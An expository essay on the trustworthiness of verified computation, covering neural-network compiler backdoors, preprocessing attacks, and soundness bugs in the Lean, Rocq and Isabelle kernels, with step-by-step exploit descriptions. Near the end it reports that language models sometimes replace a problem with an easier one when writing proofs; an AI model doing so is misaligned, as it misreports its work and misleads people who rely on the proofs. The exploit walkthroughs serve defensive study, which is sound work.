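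Some operations have no single correct result. *Mind the Gap* (2025), which compares chips from several manufacturers, describes an operation that writes values to listed positions. When the list contained the same position twice, Nvidia hardware always gave the same result, while AMD hardware gave three different results over 10,000 runs. An allowance for rounding error doesn't cover this, because the values written to the same position can differ by any amount.

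An attacker can also exploit a compiler that has no bug in the usual sense. Simin Chen and colleagues showed in *Your Compiler Is Backdooring Your Model* (2025) that a supplier can design a network whose backdoor is inactive before compilation and active afterwards, even with an official, unmodified compiler.

The verified network also usually excludes *preprocessing*, the steps that turn a camera image into a list of numbers. Many systems subtract an average from each pixel and divide by a constant of about 0.25. An engineer who sets ε to 0.1 after this step has verified only changes of up to 0.025 in the original pixel values.

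Resizing can enlarge a change as well. A common method computes a new pixel from four neighbours in a row with the weights −1/16, 9/16, 9/16 and −1/16. If each neighbour changes by 0.1 in the worst direction, the new pixel changes by 0.125, so a proof for ε = 0.1 on the small image does not cover changes of 0.1 to the large one. Cruder methods are easier to attack. Reducing a 1,000 × 1,000 image to 100 × 100 by picking single pixels uses only one pixel in a hundred, so an attacker can determine the entire image that the network receives by changing just those pixels. Qixue Xiao and colleagues demonstrated attacks of this kind in 2019. The remedy is to include preprocessing in the verified function, which is simple for fixed linear steps such as resizing but much harder for JPEG decompression.

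### Repairs and their costs

Fixing the order of additions would let a verifier follow it, but it would also slow the network, because parallel hardware is fastest when it can add numbers as they become available. Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab measured part of this slowdown for language models in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). They sent one prompt to a model 1,000 times with greedy decoding and got 80 different answers. After they rewrote the main calculations so that the batch size no longer affected the result, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the time rose from 26 to 42 seconds.

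Repeatability on one kind of chip can require less overhead. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports tests of a 7-billion-parameter model on seven Nvidia products. Results were identical across ten runs on each product and across products with the same generation of arithmetic units, such as the H100 and H200, but differed between generations. A guarantee could therefore apply to a hardware generation instead of an individual machine. But a verifier that relies on a fixed order of operations must be given that order, and repeating a calculation doesn't reveal it. The fastest routines often come from manufacturers that don't publish their details.

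In integer arithmetic, the order of addition does not affect the result, because integer addition is exact unless the total overflows. A product of two 8-bit integers is at most 16,384 in magnitude, so a 32-bit total can hold about 130,000 of them without overflowing. Szász and colleagues see fixed-point arithmetic as a possible route to practical soundness, because the rounding error from quantization can be bounded.

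A verifier for a quantized network has to model every rounding step between layers exactly. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks*, by Thomas Henzinger, Mathias Lechner and Đorđe Žikelić, proves that exact verification of these networks against bit-level specifications is PSPACE-hard. This is believed to be harder than verifying real-valued ReLU networks, which is NP-complete. Devices may also round differently. *Why can 2 times 3 sometimes equal 7* (2021), an engineer's account of integer inference on Android phones, explains that replaying a car's decisions exactly requires keeping track of every software driver version and testing each deployment, which takes significant engineering effort.

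The most direct repair is to verify the compiled program itself. This removes the converter and the deep learning compiler from the trusted computing base, but the compiled program is much harder to analyse. The C translation that Manino and colleagues tested is a partial step, but Murray points out that the largest network in their benchmark has only 170,000 parameters. Verifying the C code also gives little assurance about a network that runs on a graphics processor using the manufacturer's own routines.

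Murray's results have a similar limit. To match the assumptions of the proof, Murray ran the networks one operation at a time on an ordinary processor and avoided TensorFlow, which replaces extremely small numbers with zero. Murray later extended the theory to that behaviour on paper, but left the merged operations and specialised low-precision chips that large deployments use to future work.

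## How proof assistants come to accept a proof of False

Murray proved the theorems about rounding in the proof assistant Rocq, formerly called Coq, and the developers of cake_lpr used another to prove their checker correct. Each result depends on its proof assistant's kernel. People now rely on kernels even for proofs that nobody could read. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, the proof is roughly 17 million lines of code for the proof assistant Lean.

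A kernel's worst failure is to accept a *proof of False*, meaning a proof of a contradiction, because every other statement follows from it. A derivation of False from contradictory assumptions is valid, however, and a kernel should accept it. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025), which describes a large collaborative algebra project that used Lean, reserves the term "soundness bug" for a kernel defect that lets someone prove False without such assumptions.

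### What a kernel does

HOL Light and Isabelle use a design from the 1970s that keeps no record of a proof's steps. Robin Milner introduced it with Edinburgh LCF. The kernel defines a data type for theorems, each consisting of a list of assumptions and a conclusion. Any code can read a theorem, but only the kernel's functions can create one. HOL Light has ten such functions for inference. One takes the theorems $s=t$ and $t=u$ and returns the theorem $s=u$, or reports an error if the middle terms don't match.

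A proof-search program outside the kernel can be as complicated as its author likes, because it has to call the kernel's functions to get a theorem. If it has a bug, it may fail or prove something useless, but it cannot produce a false theorem. Paulson (2026) writes in *Why not just use Lean?* that the programming language's abstraction barriers make cheating impossible. Relying on these barriers puts the language in the trusted computing base. HOL Light is written in OCaml, which includes a function that bypasses them.

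Rocq and Lean instead treat a statement as a type and a proof as a value of that type. A proof of "A implies B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. False is a type with no values. Any tool that finds a proof must give the kernel a complete *proof term*. The kernel then works out the term's type and compares it with the statement.

That comparison can require computation. A list of length 2 + 2 should count as a list of length 4, so the kernel has to evaluate the sum. But evaluation does not prove every equation. Paulson points out that for an unknown number $N$, a type that mentions $N+1$ differs from the same type with $1+N$. Addition is usually defined by recursion on the second number, so $N+1$ simplifies to "the number after $N$", while $1+N$ cannot be simplified until $N$ is known. A kernel of this kind therefore needs a type checker, an evaluator, and rules for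 the types that users define.

### Wrong rules and wrong code

A proof assistant's kernel can accept a proof of False because its logic is inconsistent or because its code does not follow the logic. The operating-system kernel seL4 was verified in Isabelle, and its developers address these two possibilities separately in *What the Proofs Assume*. They assume that the axioms of higher-order logic are consistent and that Isabelle checked their particular proof correctly, and they consider both very likely to be true.

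The evidence that a logic is consistent is usually a proof in a stronger theory. Gödel showed that a consistent theory of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, so every such proof has to assume more than the logic itself does. In 2019, Mario Carneiro proved that Lean's logic is consistent if ordinary set theory is consistent with certain very large infinite sets added. *Bennett's Conjecture in Lean 4* (2026) relies on this result because it shows that one statement does not follow from others by building a model in which the others hold and it fails, and the model would establish nothing if Lean could prove False.

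Carneiro's result is about the rules. It does not say whether the kernel's code applies them correctly.

### A type that proves False

In Rocq and Lean, users can define an *inductive type* by listing its constructors, the functions that build its values. For example, the natural numbers have two constructors, zero and a function that takes a number to the next one. Suppose a kernel also accepted a type called Bad with the single constructor

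$$\text{mk}:(\text{Bad}\to\text{False})\to\text{Bad}.$$

We could then prove False in a few steps:

1. Every value of Bad has the form $\text{mk}\,g$, where $g$ is a function from Bad to False. Given the value, we can recover $g$.
2. Define $f(\text{mk}\,g)=g(\text{mk}\,g)$. Since $\text{mk}\,g$ is a value of Bad, $g$ accepts it and returns a value of False. So $f$ is a function from Bad to False.
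3. That is exactly the kind of function that mk accepts, so $\text{mk}\,f$ is a value of Bad.
4. Apply $f$ to it. The result, $f(\text{mk}\,f)$, is a value of False.

A function from Bad to False is a proof that Bad is empty, and mk turns any such proof into a value of Bad. Bad is therefore empty exactly when it isn't, much as the sentence "this sentence is false" is true exactly when it's false. By the definition of $f$, evaluating $f(\text{mk}\,f)$ gives $f(\text{mk}\,f)$ again, so the computation never ends.

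To prevent this, kernels check *positivity*, which requires that the new type not appear to the left of an arrow in the type of any constructor argument. The natural numbers pass because the constructor for the next number takes a number, so there is no arrow. A type Tree whose constructor takes a function from numbers to Tree also passes, because Tree is to the right of the arrow. Bad fails because it appears to the left of an arrow in the type of its constructor's argument.

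The arrow is harder to detect when a definition hides it. If a user first defines $\text{Neg}(X)$ as $X\to\text{False}$, the constructor can be written as $\text{mk}:\text{Neg}(\text{Bad})\to\text{Bad}$, and the kernel has to expand Neg to detect the problem. Neg could also be an inductive type itself, which would make Bad a *nested* type. Kernels can't simply ban nested types, because they are useful for defining structures such as a tree whose nodes each hold a list of smaller trees. Lean's kernel handles nesting by generating a special copy of the outer type, here a type of lists of trees, and checking it together with the tree type.

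A kernel must also rule out recursion that never terminates. If it accepted $f(n)=f(n)$ as the definition of a function from numbers to False, $f(0)$ would be a proof of False. Rocq's kernel checks that each recursive call receives a smaller part of the original argument. Lean's kernel doesn't need this check because it allows only a standard form of recursion that it generates for each inductive type.

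### Bugs in the checks on inductive types

Lean's 2026 release notes for version 4.33.0, from August, list twelve changes to the kernel. Five of them fix soundness issues, and a sixth fixes a possible one. Several involve nested types:

- The kernel gives its special copies names containing "_nested". A user could choose a name that clashed with one of them, so the kernel now rejects such names.
- When the outer type had a parameter that its constructors never used, the parameter disappeared from the special copy, and the kernel never checked what the user had supplied for it. This bug was behind a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture in July. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, described it in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug 14576* as "an implementation bug, not a hole in Lean's meta-theory".

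Another fix concerns Prop, the universe (a type whose members are types) that contains Lean's statements. Lean treats all proofs of the same statement as equal. If A and B are both true, for example, "A or B" can be proved from either one, and the two proofs are equal. A function that returned 0 for the proof from A and 1 for the proof from B would therefore make 0 equal to 1. To prevent this, Lean restricts what a function can extract from a proof. To apply the restriction, the kernel has to detect that a type belongs to Prop, even when its universe is written as an expression that simplifies to Prop. The August release fixed a case in which the kernel failed to detect this.

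Under a further restriction, described in Lean's notes for a preview of version 4.34.0, an inductive type may now appear inside its own declaration only with the declaration's own parameters. Other uses could escape the kernel's checks, for instance when a computation erased them. The final version, released in September, fixed three more soundness issues, which were found through adversarial testing with AI, according to its notes.

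### When the logic itself is inconsistent

Per Martin-Löf's first type theory, from 1971, had a type of all types, which contained itself. Jean-Yves Girard soon showed that this leads to a contradiction, now called *Girard's paradox*.

The idea comes from an older paradox about orderings. An ordering is *well-founded* if it has no infinite descending chain. The natural numbers are well-founded, because counting down from any number eventually stops. Let Ω be the collection of all well-founded orderings, where one is smaller than another if it fits inside the other below some element. Ω is also well-founded. Every well-founded ordering fits inside Ω below some element, so Ω is smaller than itself. This gives an infinite descending chain, Ω > Ω > Ω > …, which contradicts the claim that Ω is well-founded.

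Modern systems prevent this by arranging types in levels. A type that collects all the types at one level belongs to the next level up, so Ω is not one of the orderings it collects. Rocq's kernel records constraints of the form "level $i$ is below level $j$" and rejects any set of constraints that forms a cycle. If the code loses a constraint, the paradox can return even though the theory is consistent. The announcement of Coq 8.7.2 reports a critical bug in how the virtual machine, a fast evaluator inside the kernel, handled these levels. The bug had been in every release since 8.5, about two years earlier.

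Ondřej Kunčar and Andrei Popescu found a contradiction in Isabelle's rules for definitions, which they described in *A Consistent Foundation for Isabelle/HOL* (2015). Isabelle lets users declare a constant before defining it. Suppose we declare a constant $c$ that is either true or false, and then define a type $T$ whose elements are "true" and $c$. Finally, we define

$$c\;=\;\text{“}T\text{ has two different elements.”}$$

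If $c$ is true, $T$ contains only "true", so it does not have two different elements and $c$ is false. If $c$ is false, $T$ contains both "true" and "false", so $c$ is true.

Isabelle already rejected circular definitions of constants, but its check missed cycles that passed through a type. The mistake was in the rules, not in the code that applied them. Kunčar and Popescu proved that Isabelle's logic is consistent if the check also covers dependencies through types, and Isabelle's developers adopted the change. As with Bad, the error was in the part of the system that lets users introduce new types and constants, not in the basic inference functions.

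Some inconsistencies appear only when a user adds an axiom. In 2013, Maxime Dénès and Daniel Schepler exploited Rocq's overly permissive termination check to refute propositional extensionality, the principle that two statements are equal if each implies the other. Many mathematicians take this principle for granted, and anyone who had added it to Rocq as an axiom could have proved False.

### Rocq's record

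Rocq's developers publish a list of critical bugs found in released versions. They group the bugs by component, including the module system, universe levels, the termination check and the fast evaluators. For each bug, they typically record which versions it affected, who found it, whether anyone has exploited it and how likely a user was to run into it.

An old bug in Rocq's virtual machine shows why fast evaluators are risky. The virtual machine identified each constructor of a type by a small number, and when a type had more than 256 constructors, two could get the same number. The evaluator then treated them as equal. But Rocq's logic can prove that different constructors are never equal, so combining the two results gives a proof of False.

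*Coq Coq Correct!* (2020), by Matthieu Sozeau and colleagues, reports that one critical bug a year has been found in Coq on average. They trust Coq's underlying theory but are less sure of the implementation, because an efficient type checker relies on many unwritten assumptions that later changes to the code can break.

Publishing a list of soundness bugs makes Rocq look worse than a system whose developers keep no such list. The list gives users evidence about which features are risky, but it also helps attackers guess where the next bug might be.

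### AI searches for proofs of False

In March 2026, Stérin used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with hints from an expert, to search for proofs of False. It found seven in Rocq and none in Lean's official kernel. It also found two in nanoda and one in lean4lean, which are independently written checkers for Lean proofs.

Stérin cautions that the hints were not equal across the systems, so the results don't show that Lean's kernel was more reliable than Rocq's. Still, the rate at which people had found bugs was a poor guide to how many remained. If each of the seven proofs exploited a different bug, the experiment found as many bugs as Rocq's users and developers would normally find in seven years.

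The zero for Lean is much weaker evidence of soundness than the seven for Rocq is of unsoundness, because a single proof of False shows that a kernel is unsound, while no number of failed searches can show that it is sound. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$*, make this point about exploits in general and prove that it holds however good the program proposing the candidates is. Only four months after the Lean search, someone found a bug that it had missed.

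### Lean bug #14484

In July 2026, Patrick Hulin found a soundness bug in Lean's kernel with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from OpenAI. It involved *opaque* declarations, which introduce a constant while hiding its definition from later proofs. For ordinary definitions and theorems, the kernel checks that the term contains no *free variables* (variables that nothing in the term introduces), but it skipped this check for opaque declarations.

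By itself, this should have done no harm, because the type checker would normally reject a variable it didn't recognise. But the type checker also keeps a cache of types that it has already worked out, as VulnCheck's *Lean 4 before 4.32.2 Kernel Accepts Opaque Declaration* explains. The attack used both:

1. The attacker gets the kernel to create a temporary variable $x$ of type False. This is legitimate, since many proofs begin "suppose we had a proof of False". The kernel stores the type of $x$ in its cache.
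2. The attacker restores the earlier context, so $x$ is no longer available, but the cache entry remains.
3. The attacker submits an opaque declaration whose entire value is $x$. The kernel looks in the cache before it checks whether $x$ is still available, finds the type False, and accepts the declaration.

The result is a constant of type False, from which anything follows. The kernel accepts it with every check switched on, and Lean lists no extra axioms among the proof's dependencies.

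To exploit the bug, an attacker needs a malicious *metaprogram*, a program that runs while Lean processes a file and can send declarations directly to the kernel. It must also run in the same process as the kernel. Lean's 2026 release notes for version 4.32.1 argue that the bug created no new way to attack the system, because such a metaprogram already had cruder ways to get a bad proof accepted. They add that the bug did not affect comparator, the tool Lean's developers recommend for checking possibly dishonest proofs. Comparator checks an exported copy of the proof, so the attacker can't use the leftover cache entry.

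VulnCheck rated the bug as medium severity, 6.8 out of 10. Both assessments are reasonable. The bug posed little danger to people checking their own work or using comparator, but anyone who ran a stranger's Lean project and relied on the kernel's result and the list of axioms had no protection.

The bug probably already existed when Stérin ran his experiment. OSV's *CVE-2026-72711* (2026), a public vulnerability record, lists affected versions going back to the early previews of Lean 4. It gives 4.32.2 as the first fixed version, whereas according to Lean's notes, 4.32.1 contained the fix.

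### How much belongs in a kernel?

After the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, Paulson asked *Why is it all in the kernel?* on his blog, Machine Logic. He objected to putting inductive types and recursive functions in the kernel at all. He acknowledged that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too, and that someone might find a terrible new one tomorrow.

HOL Light and Isabelle construct inductive types with code outside the kernel, and the kernel checks each step as an ordinary proof. To get the natural numbers, for example, HOL Light starts from the axiom that an infinite type exists. This provides a starting element and a function that never returns that element and never gives the same result for two different inputs. The natural numbers are then the smallest set that contains the starting element and is closed under the function.

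Suppose a bug made that code try to build something like Bad. In higher-order logic, the closest equivalent is a type with a separate element for every set of its own elements. Cantor's theorem says that no such type exists, because a collection always has more subsets than elements. The code would therefore fail to prove one of the steps, and the user would see an error message. In Lean or Rocq, a similar bug in the kernel can produce a proof of False.

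The main argument for a larger kernel is that it can compute. If a proof involves checking thousands of cases, a Rocq user can write a program that checks a case, prove once that the program is correct, and let the kernel run it. Georges Gonthier's proof of the four colour theorem used this method to check hundreds of map configurations. HOL Light would have to justify each step of the calculation with calls to its inference functions, which is usually much slower. Mathematics and Computation's *Formal proofs are not just deduction steps* (2016) argues that the traditional picture of a proof as a list of deductions leaves out too much of what proof assistants do.

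Computation also makes *dependent types* practical, which are types that mention values, such as "lists of length $n$". Without an evaluator in the kernel, users would have to prove by hand that a list of length 2 + 2 can be used as a list of length 4. Paulson replies that mathematicians need dependent types less than people think. He admits that in 2017 he would have been more cautious about what Isabelle could handle, but says that he and others have since found ways to formalise advanced mathematics without dependent types. He adds that the evaluator still leaves users with awkward cases such as $N+1$ and $1+N$, and that comparing types can take a lot of computation.

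Paulson considers stored proof terms a waste of memory. Lean treats all proofs of a statement as equal, so he sees no reason to keep "giant terms that denote nothing". But without them, a sceptic has no certificate to check. Once the kernel accepts a theorem, later proofs can cite it by name without opening its stored proof, so the terms mostly take up storage.

Lean's recent bugs support Paulson's case only in part. The errors in nested types fit it, because they were in code that HOL Light's kernel doesn't have. But bug #14484 came from a missing check combined with a cache, which could happen in any kernel that uses caching. Isabelle's circular definitions also show that keeping inductive types out of the kernel doesn't guarantee that other definitions are safe.

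Kernel size matters more clearly when someone tries to verify the kernel. John Harrison's slides *HOL Light* mention work that verified versions of HOL Light down to machine code. For Rocq, Sozeau and colleagues proved a type checker correct for a large part of the logic, but their 2020 version left out the module system, which is on Rocq's list of critical bugs. They also had to assume that every computation in the logic terminates, because Gödel's theorem prevents Rocq from proving this about its own full logic.

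## What a second, independent proof checker adds

Lean can export a finished proof as a file that contains the definitions, statements and proof terms, so a user can check it again with a different program. Leonardo de Moura argued in *Who Watches the Provers* (March 2026) that this makes a bug in any single kernel much less dangerous. Spelled out, the argument runs like this:

1. Different people can write their own kernels for Lean's logic.
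2. Their kernels will have different bugs.
3. A careful user trusts a proof only if every kernel accepts it.
4. To deceive that user, an attacker must therefore find one flaw that all the kernels share.

Four months later, the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture got past two kernels by exploiting a different flaw in each.

### One proof, two bugs

According to the Collatz conjecture, if you repeatedly halve a positive whole number when it is even, and triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you always reach 1. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a supposed disproof in Lean, produced with AI assistance. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug 14576* explains how the supposed proof passed both the official kernel and nanoda, a separate kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust.

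Bug #14576 in the official kernel was a missing check on *phantom parameters*, which are parameters that a type's constructors never use. For example, if a type Box(A, B) stores a value of type A and ignores B, a new type's definition could use Box with anything in place of B. Lean's front end, which processes ordinary source code, does check that argument, so the attacker needs a metaprogram that sends the declaration straight to the kernel.

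nanoda did check that position, but the week-old version that accepted the proof had a bug in how it handled *projections*. A projection takes one field out of a structure, such as the x-coordinate of a point, and names the kind of structure it expects. The old nanoda did not compare this name with the value's actual type, so it could accept a projection for points applied to something that was not a point.

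The false proof put an ill-typed expression in a place that the official kernel didn't check. nanoda did check it, but its projection bug made it accept the expression.

Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False and reported it on 28 July. Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour later. Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda bug, and its fix was about a week old, so an up-to-date nanoda would have rejected the proof.

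The last step of the argument for several kernels is therefore wrong, because the attack did not need a common flaw. The kernels did have different bugs in this case, as the argument claims, and this made the attack harder. In the security advisory *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, Brossard (2026) says the attack showed that independent rechecking "was not sufficient against this particular implementation flaw". That is misleading, because nanoda did not have this flaw and failed only because of a different flaw of its own.

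Kumar thinks the timing of the attack, so soon after the nanoda report, was a coincidence, but he cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the report. If it had, it needed to find only one new bug. Anyone who relies on two kernels has to keep both up to date, since attackers can use public bug reports to exploit old versions. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) recommends the latest nanoda to anyone who may receive malicious proofs, and warns that the attack also worked against comparator.

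lean4lean, a kernel written in Lean, would have been a poor choice of second checker here. Its code for inductive types is a port of the official kernel's code and had the same missing check, so one bug was enough to deceive both. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* describes it as "not really an independent implementation".

### When nanoda shares the flaw

In August, Lean's developers fixed a bug that is more direct evidence against de Moura's argument, because the official kernel and nanoda both had it. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) describes this fix and several others. The table shows how nanoda fared against four faults from July and August that could lead the official kernel to accept a proof of False.

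| Fault in Lean's kernel or runtime | nanoda |
|---|---|
| #14576: unchecked phantom parameters | Did not have the bug, but an old version accepted the proof because of another bug |
| #14806: equality tests that depend on earlier tests | Rejected both known exploits |
| #14807: wrong answer about whether something is a proposition | Accepted the same false proof |
| #14838: memory corruption when a counter overflows | Not affected |

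In the shared bug, #14807, the kernel had to check whether a value was a proof, because Lean restricts what a function can extract from proofs. The kernel simplified the relevant type and checked whether the result was Prop. If the simplification got stuck, it returned "not a proposition" instead of reporting an error, and did not apply the restriction. An attacker could then extract data from a proof and derive False. Lean's developers believe that lean4lean does not have this bug, even though it is much more closely related to the official kernel than nanoda is.

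Separate kernels might contain the same mistake because Lean has no full specification apart from the official kernel. Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, raises this problem in *Lean Kernel Arena* (Breitner, Hanson and colleagues, 2026), an online discussion. Someone who is unsure how a kernel should behave would naturally look at what the official one does.

#14806 shows what separate code can add. The kernel's equality test could confirm that $a=b$ and $b=c$ but fail to confirm that $a=c$. Its cache grouped terms it had found equal, so the answer for $a=c$ could change after the other two tests. An attacker used this to make the kernel generate a faulty *recursor*, the rule for recursion over an inductive type. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "rec-missing-ih"* explains that affected kernels generate the same faulty recursor again when they recheck the exported proof, while kernels that construct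 recursors independently reject it. Running the official kernel a second time would therefore not have caught the attack.

A kernel written in another language can also avoid bugs in the software that Lean's kernel relies on. The memory corruption in #14838 came from Lean's runtime, which nanoda doesn't use. Versions of the GMP arithmetic library before 6.3.0 have bugs that can make Lean give unsound results, but these bugs don't affect kernels that do their arithmetic without GMP.

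The table lists only faults found in Lean, so it does not show that nanoda is the safer kernel. Stérin used an AI model to look for proofs of False and found two in nanoda and none in the official kernel.

### What failure rates leave out

John Knight and Nancy Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs to the same specification, for part of a missile-defence system, and Knight and Leveson ran each program on a million random inputs. On average, a program failed on about 0.07% of inputs, and six never failed. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, roughly ten times as many as expected if failures were independent. Students who had worked separately had made mistakes on the same difficult cases.

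Even a small overlap matters. Suppose each of two checkers wrongly accepts a bad proof with probability 0.001. If their failures are independent, both accept it with probability 0.000001, or once in a million. Now suppose that 5% of each checker's failures have a cause that affects both. The probability becomes

$$0.05\times0.001+(0.95\times0.001)^2\approx0.000051,$$

which is about 50 times as high. The second checker still cuts the failure rate by a factor of 20, but independence would have cut it by a factor of 1,000. A third checker with the same weakness would hardly help, because the common cause alone accounts for 50 failures in a million.

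We can't learn much about an attacker from any of these figures, because an attacker submits only a proof that every checker accepts. The risk then depends on whether such a proof exists and how much work it takes to find.

If accidental failures have separate causes, the probability that both checkers fail is the product of their individual probabilities. The work needed to attack both is closer to a sum. If finding a usable bug takes 100 hours per kernel, finding one in each of two kernels takes about 200 hours, plus the time to combine them. If the kernels share a bug such as #14807, the attacker needs only 100 hours.

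The hardest part of attacking two kernels may be combining their bugs, because both kernels read the same file and each has to accept everything in it. In the Collatz attack, nanoda's bug happened to let through an expression that the official kernel would skip. Many pairs of bugs probably can't be combined this easily. A second kernel can therefore more than double the attacker's work, but nobody has measured by how much.

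AI has also made it easier to search for bugs. According to Lean's notes for version 4.34.0, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used the company's internal models to find bugs #14806, #14807 and #14838, then reported them. An OpenAI agent then wrote two different exploits for #14806. According to Brossard, de Moura predicted after the Collatz attack that such exploits would keep happening.

### The Lean Kernel Arena

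The Lean Kernel Arena is a public website that runs Lean checkers on a common set of exported proofs, both valid and invalid. Breitner counted five checkers in February 2026, and writing the tests had already exposed problems in two of them. By 28 November, the site's table had 36 rows, including checkers written in COBOL, TeX and x86-64 assembly.

The Arena ranks checkers first by how many invalid proofs they accept, then by how many valid ones they reject. Of the 36 checkers, 27 accepted none of the 97 invalid tests, but only 15 rejected all of them. The other 12 declined, crashed or ran out of time on some tests, and the Arena counts none of these as errors. That is reasonable, since a checker that gives no answer has not certified anything false. But a checker can then have no recorded errors partly because it fails to answer the difficult cases.

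Each of the remaining nine accepted at least one invalid proof. Six of them accepted the same one, a test called "rec-rule-proof-irrel-nested", even though they are written in five different programming languages, so using a different language does not guarantee different mistakes. One of the six, vow-lean-kernel, also accepted another invalid proof, although Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "vow-lean-kernel"* calls it "sound-by-construction on what it accepts".

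The number of rows overstates the number of independent checkers. The official kernel appears twice, as a stable release and a nightly build. Five other names appear twice and tenet appears three times, usually as versions in different languages or for different platforms. lean4lean derives from the official kernel. con-leche, con-ron and con-agua are written in Lean, Rust and assembly, but their similar names and identical totals on the valid and invalid tests suggest a common design.

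A fork inherits the bugs in whatever code it keeps, so a checker's origins matter more than its rank when choosing a second one. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "kiota"* says that its author wrote the program from scratch and that it is "not a nanoda fork". An earlier round included sonanoda, a nanoda fork that Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "sonanoda"* describes as an experiment that skips some of nanoda's comparisons.

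Speed is no longer much of an obstacle to running a second checker. The Arena estimates that checking Mathlib, Lean's main library of formal mathematics, takes about 34 minutes of processor time with the official kernel, 16 with nanoda, and about one with the fastest checker.

A perfect score is still weak evidence of soundness. Some of the tests are exploits that people have already found, and a checker that rejects them may still have other bugs. Mario Carneiro, lean4lean's author, points out that soundness bugs usually occur where a developer never considered that something could go wrong, and test suites tend to miss those places for the same reason.

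### Proving a checker correct

Developers can also try to prove that a single kernel follows the rules of its logic, instead of comparing several kernels. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) sets out to do this for the lean4lean kernel by defining Lean's rules formally and then proving that the program accepts a term only if the rules allow it. Lean4lean's code closely follows the official kernel. This similarity makes it a weak independent check but a good target for verification, because a proof about lean4lean would also be strong evidence about the official kernel.

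The program can check all of Mathlib, but as of the paper's September 2025 revision, its correctness proof was far from finished. Carneiro had defined the core typing rules and proved some basic facts about them, for example that the type of any well-typed term is itself a valid type. Other facts the proof needs were still conjectures, including that if a term has two types, those types are equal under Lean's rules. Carneiro's 2019 work on Lean contained a proof of this, but one step was wrong.

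That mistake does not affect the 2019 proof that Lean's logic is consistent, which can avoid the faulty step. However, that proof covers an earlier version of Lean. Lean 4 moved nested inductive types into the kernel, and Carneiro says the old proof no longer applies directly. The new project had barely started on the theory of inductive types, which is where bug #14576 turned up.

MetaRocq, formerly MetaCoq, is further along. In this project, Sozeau and colleagues proved a type checker for Rocq correct, and they later proved that it also accepts every well-typed term. They assume that every computation terminates and that the check on recursive functions is correct. The second assumption is a significant gap because, as Carneiro notes, that check has caused soundness bugs before. When Carneiro wrote, MetaRocq also could not check Rocq's standard library because it did not support every feature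 the library uses.

Candle, a verified version of HOL Light, has the most complete proof of the three. Oskar Abrahamsson, Magnus Myreen, Ramana Kumar and Thomas Sewell described it in *Candle* (2022). Their proof covers the machine code as well as the kernel's source code, and it shows that any theorem Candle produces is true in the standard interpretation of higher-order logic. They compiled Candle with CakeML, the verified compiler also used for cake_lpr, so the proof includes the compiler's correctness. They still rely on a mathematical model of the processor, on the operating system and on HOL4, the proof assistant that checked their work. They also assume that a suitable model of set theory exists.

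Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable because, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent logic like Lean's cannot prove its own consistency. Suppose a checker accepts every proof that Lean's rules allow. If Lean could prove that this checker never accepts a proof of False, it would also prove that its own rules are consistent, and it can do that only if they are inconsistent.

The theorem still allows a proof that, assuming Lean's rules are consistent, this program never accepts a proof of False. It is enough to prove that the program follows the rules, as Carneiro intends to do. Such a proof would exclude bugs like #14576 and #14807, where the code failed to apply a rule.

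Some computations in Lean are known never to terminate, so Carneiro cannot assume, as MetaRocq's developers do, that every computation does. lean4lean therefore stops with an error after 1,000 nested calls to its main functions. This limit can make it reject a valid proof but not accept an invalid one, and it is high enough to check all of Mathlib.

Some program also has to check the proof that lean4lean is correct. If that program is Lean's official kernel, a kernel bug could hide a mistake in the proof, so it would be worth running nanoda on the proof too.

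## Altered statements, extra axioms and tampering with the check

Even a kernel with no bugs can only check whether a proof is valid under the definitions and axioms it receives. A reader can still believe something false if the theorem doesn't mean what it appears to mean, the proof depends on an extra assumption, or code in the submission interferes with the check.

### When a theorem does not mean what it appears to mean

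*A better Lean checker* (Rute, 2025) gives a two-line Lean file that appears to prove 1 + 0 = 0. The first line redefines the plus sign for natural numbers as multiplication. The theorem therefore means 1 × 0 = 0, which is true, so the kernel correctly accepts it, but Lean displays it as "1 + 0 = 0". The file builds without errors and passes lean4checker, which rechecks finished proofs with the kernel. Lean's command for listing a proof's axioms also shows nothing wrong.

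Wiedijk's *Pollack-inconsistency* (2012) named a related failure after Pollack, who had raised the problem of misleading displays. A system is *Pollack-consistent* if reading back any formula it prints gives the same formula. Suppose a system lets a user define a constant that equals 1 but whose name looks like "0". It would print the true theorem that 1 equals this constant as "1 = 0". Typing that text back in would produce a false statement about ordinary zero. According to Kubota, Wiedijk examined HOL Light, Isabelle and other systems.

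Passing this test does not guarantee that the display is accurate. A system that printed "true" for false and also read "true" as false would pass. Rute's example would also pass if the text were read back in the same file, where plus still means multiplication.

Many misleading statements are honest mistakes. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0, so $(n-1)+1=n$ fails at $n=0$. A mistake can also make a theorem *vacuous*, which means its assumptions contradict each other and any conclusion follows. For example, anything can be proved about a natural number less than 0. Rute (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, reports both false and vacuous problems in ProverBench, a set of test problems that the AI company DeepSeek released with its theorem prover. He says every new benchmark has such errors.

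Jones (2026) warns in *Bugs in LLM generated proofs* that language models sometimes replace a problem with one that is easier to prove, without showing that the two are equivalent. *ProofGate*, a tool for auditing AI-written proofs, therefore checks separately whether the proof is genuine, whether the formal statement matches the original problem, and whether the problem is vacuous.

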